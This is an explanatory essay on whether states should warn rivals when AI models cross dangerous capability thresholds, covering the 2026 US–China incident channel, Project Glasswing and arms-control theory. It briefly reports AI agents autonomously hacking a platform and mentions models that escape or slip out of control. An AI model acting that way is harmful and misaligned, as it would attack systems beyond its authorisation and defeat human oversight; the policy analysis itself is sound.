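# Whether warning rival states of dangerous AI capabilities speeds up the AI race

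## What a capability warning is and what a rival can learn from it

A capability warning is a message from one government telling another that an AI system can now do something dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests a new model before release and finds that it can carry out an entire break-in to a well-defended computer network without human help. The laboratory reports the result to its government because the two had agreed beforehand that it would count as dangerous. Nothing has gone wrong, since the model is still on the laboratory's own servers and has attacked only test networks. A few officials now have to decide whether to tell their country's main rival.

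If officials warn a rival state about a model that could be used to attack computer systems, the rival can start repairing those of its hospitals, banks and power companies before anyone attacks them with such a model. The rival also learns that it is behind, and roughly how far. It may then speed up development, and its developers may test less as a result. If the officials don't warn the rival, both the lead and the danger stay hidden from it for a while.

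In practice the question arises mainly between the United States and China. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that companies in these two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. Neither has said publicly whether the channel would carry a message like the one in the example.

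### Terms

A *capability crossing* is the point at which testers find that an AI system can do something that people agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. The crossing is dated from the discovery, so a model may have had the ability for weeks before anyone ran the right test. Someone has to set the threshold beforehand, whether a developer in its own safety policy, a legislature, or two governments together. Without a set threshold, officials could treat any impressive test result as a crossing, or none.

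A *threshold notification*, or "warning" for short, is a message from one government to another reporting that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. The message may be secret, and it is separate from anything published or sold by the laboratory that built the system.

The *frontier* is the most advanced AI capability that anyone has reached, released or not. A developer's *internal capability* is what its unreleased systems can do, which may exceed what any product on the market can do. In the example, the rival could test every model the laboratory sells and still misjudge the frontier.

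A state's *lead* over another, or the *gap* between them, is how far ahead it is, measured in months or in capability. A six-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast than when it is slow.

*Racing* means developing AI faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. For example, a company is racing if it drops a month of safety tests for fear of being overtaken. Working quickly for another reason, such as to please customers, does not count as racing.

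### The contents of a warning

A full warning about the model in the example would have six parts. Each has some use for defence, and each gives something away.

| Part of the message | Use for defence | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is possible | A reason to prepare at all | Work towards it can succeed |
| The sender has it | Who might use it, or lose it to thieves | Who is ahead |
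| Date of the crossing | How long the danger has existed | The length of the lead |
| How testers measured it | How serious the danger is | A scale on which to place its own models |
| Hints of how developers built it | Which other developers may be close | Which methods to try |
| Recommended protection | What to repair, and in what order | Which weaknesses the model exploits |

A sender can leave some of these out, but even the vaguest honest warning reveals that the capability is possible. If the rival's researchers disagreed about whether current methods could produce such a model, a warning they believe will settle the disagreement.

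The sender can more easily obscure whether it already has such a model. A government could write that models of this kind "may appear within a year" without mentioning that it already has one. The recipient will wonder how the sender knows. It also has less reason to spend money in response to a forecast than to a report of an existing model, so this secrecy makes the warning somewhat less useful.

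Leaving out the date conceals less than one might expect. Suppose the rival's own tests suggest that its best model will reach the same threshold in nine months. If the message gives the crossing as two months ago, the rival can add the two figures:

lead = time the rival still needs + time since the sender's crossing = 9 + 2 = 11 months.

If the message gives no date, the rival still knows that the crossing came before the message, so the lead is at least nine months. The sender has hidden only the time between the crossing and the message. Where governments have promised to warn promptly, that delay is close to zero, and the rival can use the date the message arrives instead. The least certain part of the calculation is the rival's forecast of its own progress, which could easily be wrong by more than two months.

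The calculation also assumes that both sides mean the same thing by the threshold. "Our model crossed the cyber threshold" could describe a system that breaks into one test network in a hundred attempts, or one that succeeds nine times out of ten. To judge how worried to be, the recipient needs to know what the test networks were like, how often the model succeeded and whether the testers gave it any help. The same details would let the recipient run the test on its own models, compare the results and use the test as a training target.

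A warning can give a rival hints about how to build the model, even though no government would include instructions. For example, a defender would want to know that the attack took two hundred copies of the model working together for a day, but a rival developer would also learn something from this about how to arrange copies of its own model.

General protective advice is the safest part of a warning to share. "Repair your mail servers first" reveals little, and a competent defender may already know it. A list of forty unknown flaws in mail software is far more useful, but it is also a sample of the model's work, so experts can use it to judge how good the model is. The recipient's own hackers could also use the list against anyone who has not yet made the repairs. More exact advice protects better but discloses more, and careful drafting can only partly reduce that problem.

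When a state regularly warns its rival, the rival can also learn from the absence of a warning. If it trusts the state to report every capability threshold it crosses, a year without a warning is evidence that the state has crossed none. An official's decision about a single warning therefore also affects what the rival infers when no warning comes.

### Warnings about incidents

An *incident notification* reports that something has gone wrong, such as a malfunction, a theft or an attack. Two events of 2026 might qualify. Lim and Kok noted that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In the spring, US forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, according to TechSpot's *US and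 China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The error came from a chatbot's answer. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, before officials looked at the report more closely.

In the ship episode, the AI system was dangerous because it was wrong and people nearly acted on its output, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. In such a case, a quick message between the two governments can establish the facts and show that nobody meant to attack. The message discloses an embarrassing failure, but it gives the other side little reason to think it is behind in AI.

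A threshold notification, by contrast, comes before any harm, when the recipient has seen nothing and has only the sender's word. It also reveals one of the sender's strengths. Speed matters less than it does for two navies about to clash, which may have only minutes, because repairing a country's networks takes weeks or months anyway.

Incident reports and threshold notifications can overlap. A government that reported the Hugging Face attack would also be reporting that AI agents can carry out such an attack. If thieves stole the model in the opening example, an honest report of the theft would have to explain why the model was dangerous, so it would amount to a late threshold notification. Limiting governments to incident reports, as some people propose, would therefore still let some news of capabilities through.

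### The US–China channel

Talks on a channel grew out of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Accounts differ on what the two leaders settled. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, while Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reason for Washington to talk, but Beijing could also expect to learn the same things about the United States.

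On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two sides now had a dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He justified the system as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as quoted by TechSpot, but did not explain how it would work. The United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and placed it under their existing trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue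 on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

Mutual trust was low. Twelve days before the meeting, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a charge China called groundless. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could work anyway, because it requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Sun thought named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Earlier direct lines give some reason for doubt, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

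Trump and Xi approved a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI incidents" instead, which matches the wording of China's State Council. Neither government defined an incident, and the Chinese list covers the whole subject in three sentences. The Americans expected the next round of the dialogue "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries is separate.

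In November officials were still working on the channel. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent described it as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreed tests would be important for threshold notifications because they would give both governments the same standard for when a threshold has been crossed. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) pointed out that Bessent gave no starting date and did not describe how anyone would handle an alert.

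It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's main AI news from the meeting was that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the channel or a round of talks. On 24 November, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still had a caption saying the round was set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

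### What the agreement leaves open

Under the ordinary meaning of the two published texts, a model crossing a capability threshold without an incident would not set off an alert. The opening example involves no malfunction, theft or attack, so a government that said nothing would have complied with both texts. Bessent's descriptions support this reading, since he has spoken of serious incidents involving a country's models. But the two governments could decide to count the discovery of a dangerous ability as an incident, and nothing they have published rules that out.

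Some people close to the Chinese side want the two countries to agree on definitions. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out an agenda for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). Under this agenda, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The piece's examples, a model that slips out of control and a model that escapes, are both incidents, but its call for a shared grading of risks goes further. Such a grading could include what a model is able to do, which would create a capability threshold that someone could cross.

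The two governments also have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed a week after Bessent's speech. Nor have they given companies a stated part in it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that this was a key omission and that the channel would do little to reduce competition. The omission is serious for threshold notifications. A government may notice an attack on its own networks, but it learns that a threshold has been crossed inside a private laboratory only if the laboratory reports it or the government has its own testers there.

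If the two governments did extend the channel to crossings, they would have to weigh three effects. *Protection* is the harm avoided because the recipient prepared in time. *Acceleration* is the extra racing that the news causes. *Loss of credibility* happens when recipients start to take later warnings for exaggeration or bluff. In the opening example, a year without an attack could cause that loss, even if there was no attack because everyone had repaired their networks.

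## The case for warning rival states

People who want governments to share more about dangerous AI give three reasons that could justify warning a rival. A warning gives the recipient time to prepare, spares it from guessing how strong the sender is, and helps both governments see when AI has become so dangerous that both should hold back. These reasons are independent of one another. Most of the people who give them had in mind something slightly different from a threshold notification, such as incident reports or a regular exchange of data, so their arguments apply only in part.

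### Time to prepare

A dangerous ability rarely stays with one developer for long. If one laboratory can build a model that breaks into well-defended networks, others will follow, and eventually criminals will have such a model too. Defenders who hear about the ability early can repair their systems before then, rather than learning about it from the first attacks.

A government might want even its rival to be ready for dangerous AI capabilities, because the two countries' banks and hospitals run some of the same software, and a criminal attack on one country could look like an attack by the other. Bessent said in May that US–China talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University raised the same danger that month, citing both hacking and biology.

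The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models at hacking. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because users can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

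AISI measured the time from one public release to another. A warning sent when a model crosses the danger threshold would come earlier, since laboratories test models before selling them. Suppose a health service needs six months to replace old software in its hospitals, and criminals get a comparable model four months after the first one goes on sale. If the health service starts work on the day of release, criminals have two months to attack the hospitals that still use the old software. A warning two months before release would let it finish just in time.

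### What defenders did with a head start

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start of this kind. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software first. In June it added about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance said were in more than 15 countries.

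The partners quickly found serious flaws, more than 10,000 of them by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. The May figures for all flaws come from a snapshot of the company's public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

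| Open-source flaws | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws only, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All flaws, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Human labour limited how quickly flaws could be confirmed and fixed, because someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a repair. Serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 6,009 as real.

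The November share probably understates the repairs somewhat. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The number of reports had also more than tripled since May, so some maintainers had had little time to make repairs.

Critics count fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, even if the maintainer never answered the report. The larger figure better measures how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither count includes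 repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Those repairs were probably the most successful part of Glasswing.

The head start lasted less than five months. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would release the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the timing is consistent with AISI's estimate for earlier models.

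The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that there was much of a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. If he is right, attackers could have done similar work with models already on sale. AISI's tests count against this view, because some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it saw came in April, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's result also shows that Anthropic was not alone at the frontier for long.

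The lead time on any single flaw may be shorter still. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before publishing it (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's figures fit this, with duplicates in the ledger rising from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November.

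### The same notice without the model

Glasswing's partners had both notice and the model, while a foreign government that received a threshold notification would have only notice. In this case, Anthropic's public announcement of the model on 7 April gave every government that notice.

A warning alone would still have let governments do much useful defensive work. In its May update, Anthropic advised network defenders to install patches faster, tighten default settings, require multi-factor authentication and keep full logs. None of these steps requires access to Mythos Preview, and most help against flaws that nobody has found yet. A government could also have told its agencies to search their own code with models already on the market. Businesses using one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws within three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning tool. They fixed flaws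 faster than the open-source projects did, largely because they were working on their own code.

A rival would have benefited from other people's repairs too. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, anyone in any country can install the new version. But according to Anthropic's dashboard, a released repair may not be widely installed. A government can speed up installation, for example by giving hospitals money and a deadline.

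Notice would have helped much less with software that only the recipient's country uses. No Glasswing partner would have had a reason to examine a provincial power company's control system, and the recipient's government could not have used the model to do so. Weaker models would have found some of the flaws but missed the most sophisticated ones.

Early notice is most valuable for the systems that take longest to repair. Anthropic concedes that 30 or 45 days will not always be enough for critical infrastructure. A power company that must wait for a planned shutdown to change its software gains little from a list of flaws sent a month before attacks begin. A vague warning six months ahead is more useful to it, and also reveals less about the sender's model.

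### Worst-case guesses

Officials who can't see inside a rival's laboratories have to guess at its capabilities. Careful planners tend to guess high, because underestimating the rival could lose them the race, while overestimating it seems only to waste money. They then build more data centres than they need and allow less time for safety tests. The rival sees the construction, raises its own estimate and does the same. An honest account of each side's capabilities could interrupt this cycle.

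Planners fear underestimating a rival's capabilities because the stakes look so large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. An official who believes this will do a great deal to avoid even a small chance of falling that far behind.

Two Chinese scholars quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue* describe parts of the same process. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that each country pursues a technological edge to feel safer, but that without limits both accept, the pursuit can leave both less safe. Xiao argues that talk of an AI race amplifies mistrust, and warns that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. These are arguments about how states behave, and neither scholar measured how often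 governments overestimate a rival's AI.

Governments already test some of their rivals' AI models instead of guessing what they can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on shorter hacking tasks. An American official who had feared that China was level could use these results to correct that belief. But both bodies tested a model that anyone could download. Neither the US nor China has comparable figures for the other's unreleased models, which are the ones a warning would be about.

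A warning calms the recipient only if the truth is better than the recipient feared. Suppose Chinese planners think the American lead is probably four months, but see a one-in-five chance that it is 18 months and prepare for that. A message showing a four-month lead would let them relax, but one showing an 18-month lead would confirm their fear. If they estimate the lead correctly on average, honest news will raise their estimates about as much as it lowers them. The case for warning is therefore strongest when planners prepare for the worst case regardless of its odds, because any news that rules it out is a relief.

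A threshold notification is also an awkward way to reassure a rival, because it always reports that a model has gained a dangerous capability. It can still reassure if the details show limits, such as a success rate of one in ten attempts. Regular notifications can also reassure, because the rival can then take some comfort when none arrives. The argument that warnings reassure rivals is therefore stronger for routine exchange than for a single warning.

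### Knowing when to stop

Third, neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down alone, because each would expect the other to overtake it. They could agree to slow down together, but only if both could tell that it was time to do so.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, makes this argument at length in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett asks whether governments that later want to stop AI development will still be able to. They would find it much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to control one that already exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a handful of chips can run it. Its developer also cannot prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. Governments therefore need to act before anyone trains the most dangerous models,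 so they need to know how close each country is to training one.

Barnett recommends that governments first require their own developers to report their capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. The United States and China should then share information, such as where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Barnett argues that sharing would build the diplomatic foundation for a later inspection regime and help each state judge whether its rival is approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. The locations matter because Barnett's plan for a halt depends on gathering AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.

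Barnett thinks mistrust does not rule this out. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but they accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms-control treaties. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI, but might if they came to see it as the way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

Some Chinese scholars also want a mutual exchange, though of less sensitive material. Cai wants the two countries to exchange safety-incident reports, methods of evaluating models and methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint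 or parallel exercises. Neither scholar speaks for the Chinese government. They also don't ask for reports on unreleased models, although Cai comes closer to doing so by including early warning among the mechanisms that the two sides should build.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body for such exchanges. It would agree on definitions, routinely share information on risks, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from it that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them.

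Barnett wants restraint to begin before anyone has built the dangerous system, but a government sends a threshold notification only after a model has crossed the threshold. The two governments would therefore have to set the threshold well below the real danger, for example at a model that does part of the work of AI research. That would be difficult because, as Barnett admits, nobody knows where the point of no return lies and current tests often miss important abilities.

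A warning is also hard to undo. Once a rival knows that a catastrophically dangerous model exists, the owner currently has no way to convince it that every copy has been deleted, so the rival may go on suspecting that the model is in use. Warning the rival when a model is only approaching that level would avoid this problem, which is another reason to set a low threshold for warning.

### Acting on the notice

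The case for warning assumes that the recipient can act on what it learns. Hacking is a favourable case, because repairs exist and work against every attacker. Even so, maintainers with a full report often took months to make repairs, and a poor country with few security engineers would take longer. Biological weapons may be a harder case. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders there, so several months' notice might not provide much protection.

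The preparation argument also assumes that the recipient would rather defend itself than copy the sender, but a warning doesn't oblige it to make that choice. A government could put its best engineers to work on repairs or on building the same model, and a large state could do both. In August, Z.ai built a model close to the best American ones at hacking, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, Axios reported. This is some evidence that a follower can be cautious, though two weeks is short compared with the months that repairs take. It is weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a secret warning.

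In his essay, Amodei wants countries to coordinate against AI's risks within a coalition led by democracies. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. This plan does not rely on a rival preferring defence.

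## The case for staying silent

One reason to stay silent is that a state can't control how its rival responds to a warning. If the rival copies the model instead of repairing its own systems, the state that sent the warning has given away part of its lead for nothing and can't take the warning back.

Suppose the US government tells Beijing that an American laboratory has built the network-hacking model. Chinese officials may have read similar claims in the press and dismissed them as advertising. An official message is harder to dismiss, and people inside the Chinese system can use it to argue for things they probably already wanted. A ministry can attach it to a request for more data centres, a developer can cite it when asking regulators for a shorter safety review, and an intelligence service can use it to justify breaking into American laboratories.

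Most people who have made some version of this case were writing about safety talks, arms control or a slowdown, so their reasons only partly apply to warnings.

### Sceptics of exchange with China

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit, he argued that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the two countries' 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. McGuire put China eight months behind the United States, and thinks a smaller gap would make it easier for China to threaten the United States with AI.

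The Geneva meeting shows that China wanted chips, but it offers little evidence of how China would use a warning. McGuire's own strategy may even depend on warnings. He expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only once it believes that the American lead is wide and growing, and Beijing is unlikely to believe that if Washington hides its best models.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject cooperation altogether and advise the United States to deny China the technology and develop AI as fast as possible. They expect China to sign agreements and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. They also argue that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons concerned, while cheating opponents learned more. Their main examples are German violations of the Versailles Treaty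 and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They leave out agreements that worked better, such as the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited the building of large warships for over a decade.

Semafor asked three senators in May about the planned talks, and their views did not follow party lines. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Blumenthal's fear applies more to long meetings between engineers than to a short message.

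Senior officials and politicians also argue that the United States must not slow down. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump said slowing AI development would help China catch up. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its edge under a moratorium. If the United States won't slow down in any case, helping both sides recognise when to stop is no longer a reason to warn.

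But wanting to keep a lead doesn't commit anyone to secrecy. Qi also quoted Bessent saying it was important to stay ahead of China, and within days Bessent announced the American proposal for a notification system.

### Talks about methods only

Some supporters of talks would keep most capability news out of them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes that the US and China compare ways of testing models for extreme risks. But he would not let either side share specialised biological knowledge or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. He also wants the US government to consult AI developers so that its negotiators don't accidentally reveal trade or security secrets. A full threshold notification could break these limits, since the recipient would want to know exactly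 how the testers got the model to do what it did.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings of technical experts. Each side would describe its own tests and safeguards, without bargaining or making its conduct depend on the other's. The two sides would discuss red lines only after building some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest that the governments might promise to contact each other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development." An AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold might qualify, so even this modest plan could include a warning.

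### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rival states seldom agree to stop arming, even though both would save money, because the inspections that would check compliance reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone sees a success at once. If the attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*. Either way the agreement ends, and the arming state loses up to *S*, the whole value that the agreement creates. New weapons would bring it a gain of *G*. Leaving out the model's discount for future periods, the state keeps its word if

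[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If one attempt in five succeeds, the watcher must detect at least one in eight of the failed attempts, and if two in five succeed, it must detect at least half. A state that can arm faster is more likely to succeed, so its rival has to watch it more closely.

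There is also an upper limit on openness. The more the watcher sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The two states can agree only if

openness needed for trust ≤ openness that is safe to give.

Weapons that resemble civilian technology require more inspection, because inspectors must look harder to tell them apart. States can accept less inspection if they keep other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are easier to distinguish from civilian technology. Advanced AI looks difficult to limit for both reasons. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and an inspector checking for the dangerous one would be working close to the company's most valuable secrets.

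The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies, because those limits would have needed inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after American officials devised a narrower method. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

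Coe and Vaynman study arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but it is unknown how much of that spending was caused by the trade-off between transparency and security. Their evidence also consists largely of what officials feared inspections would do, which is not always what inspections would have done.

A capability warning involves neither an arms limit nor an inspector. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and note that a reader may infer things from a report that its author meant to hide. Their reasoning carries over in four steps:

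1. The sender wants the rival to take the danger seriously, so it needs to include convincing detail, such as test results.
2. The same detail shows the rival how far behind it is and gives its developers a target.
3. The sender foresees this and cuts the detail.
4. The rival receives a vague claim from a competitor and ignores it. If no version is both convincing and safe, the sender does better to say nothing.

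A warning is riskier than a treaty inspection in one respect, because a state that exploits what it learns from an inspection may lose the treaty, while the recipient of a single warning has nothing to lose. But a rival needs less detail to protect itself than to trust the sender. The trade-off between giving enough detail and giving the rival something to exploit is therefore severe for a warning meant to reassure the rival about the size of the lead, and much milder for one that mainly gives protective advice.

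Most of the historical cases concern states hiding weaknesses, while a threshold notification reveals a strength. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may also conceal its military strength, even at the risk of war, because an informed opponent would take countermeasures. Faster AI development would be one such countermeasure.

### The weaker side's fears

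In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The Admiralty thought Britain was safe only as long as other countries didn't know about the shortages. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

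China could face a similar problem with AI. If both countries report each crossing promptly, and China reports one eight months after the United States, Washington learns that China is eight months behind. If China also reports how many chips the developer used, American officials can judge how well their export controls are working. Chinese officials have reason to fear what Washington would do with this information, because McGuire wants to tighten those controls until the lead reaches 18 or 24 months. The former US officials who told Chow that talks would reveal China's vulnerabilities also gave Chinese officials reason to worry.

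Chinese public statements mostly express a related worry, that the leading country uses safety to stay ahead. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Lim and Kok noted that Beijing objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Some people in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a way to obtain Chinese technical secrets. This suspicion is closer to the British fear, but there is less public evidence of it than of the fear of being held back.

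### Permanent secrecy, delay and telling allies only

A government that decides against an immediate warning still has to choose how long to stay silent, and towards whom.

*Permanent secrecy* means never telling the rival. It protects the lead longest, but it suits only a model that nobody sells or visibly uses. An intelligence agency might keep its own hacking system secret for years, but a private laboratory that has spent billions on a model will want customers, and the rival can test the model once it is released.

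Under *delay until defences are ready*, the government repairs its own country's systems before warning the rival. This protects the sender if the rival copies the model quickly and attacks. But deciding when defences are ready is difficult. Open-source maintainers were still far from finishing their Glasswing repairs when Z.ai produced a comparable model, so a government that waited for the repairs would have warned China too late to be useful. Waiting a fixed period, such as 60 days from the crossing, would avoid this problem. Even then, the repairs might reveal the secret, because people would ask about a sudden burst of fixes in a popular browser.

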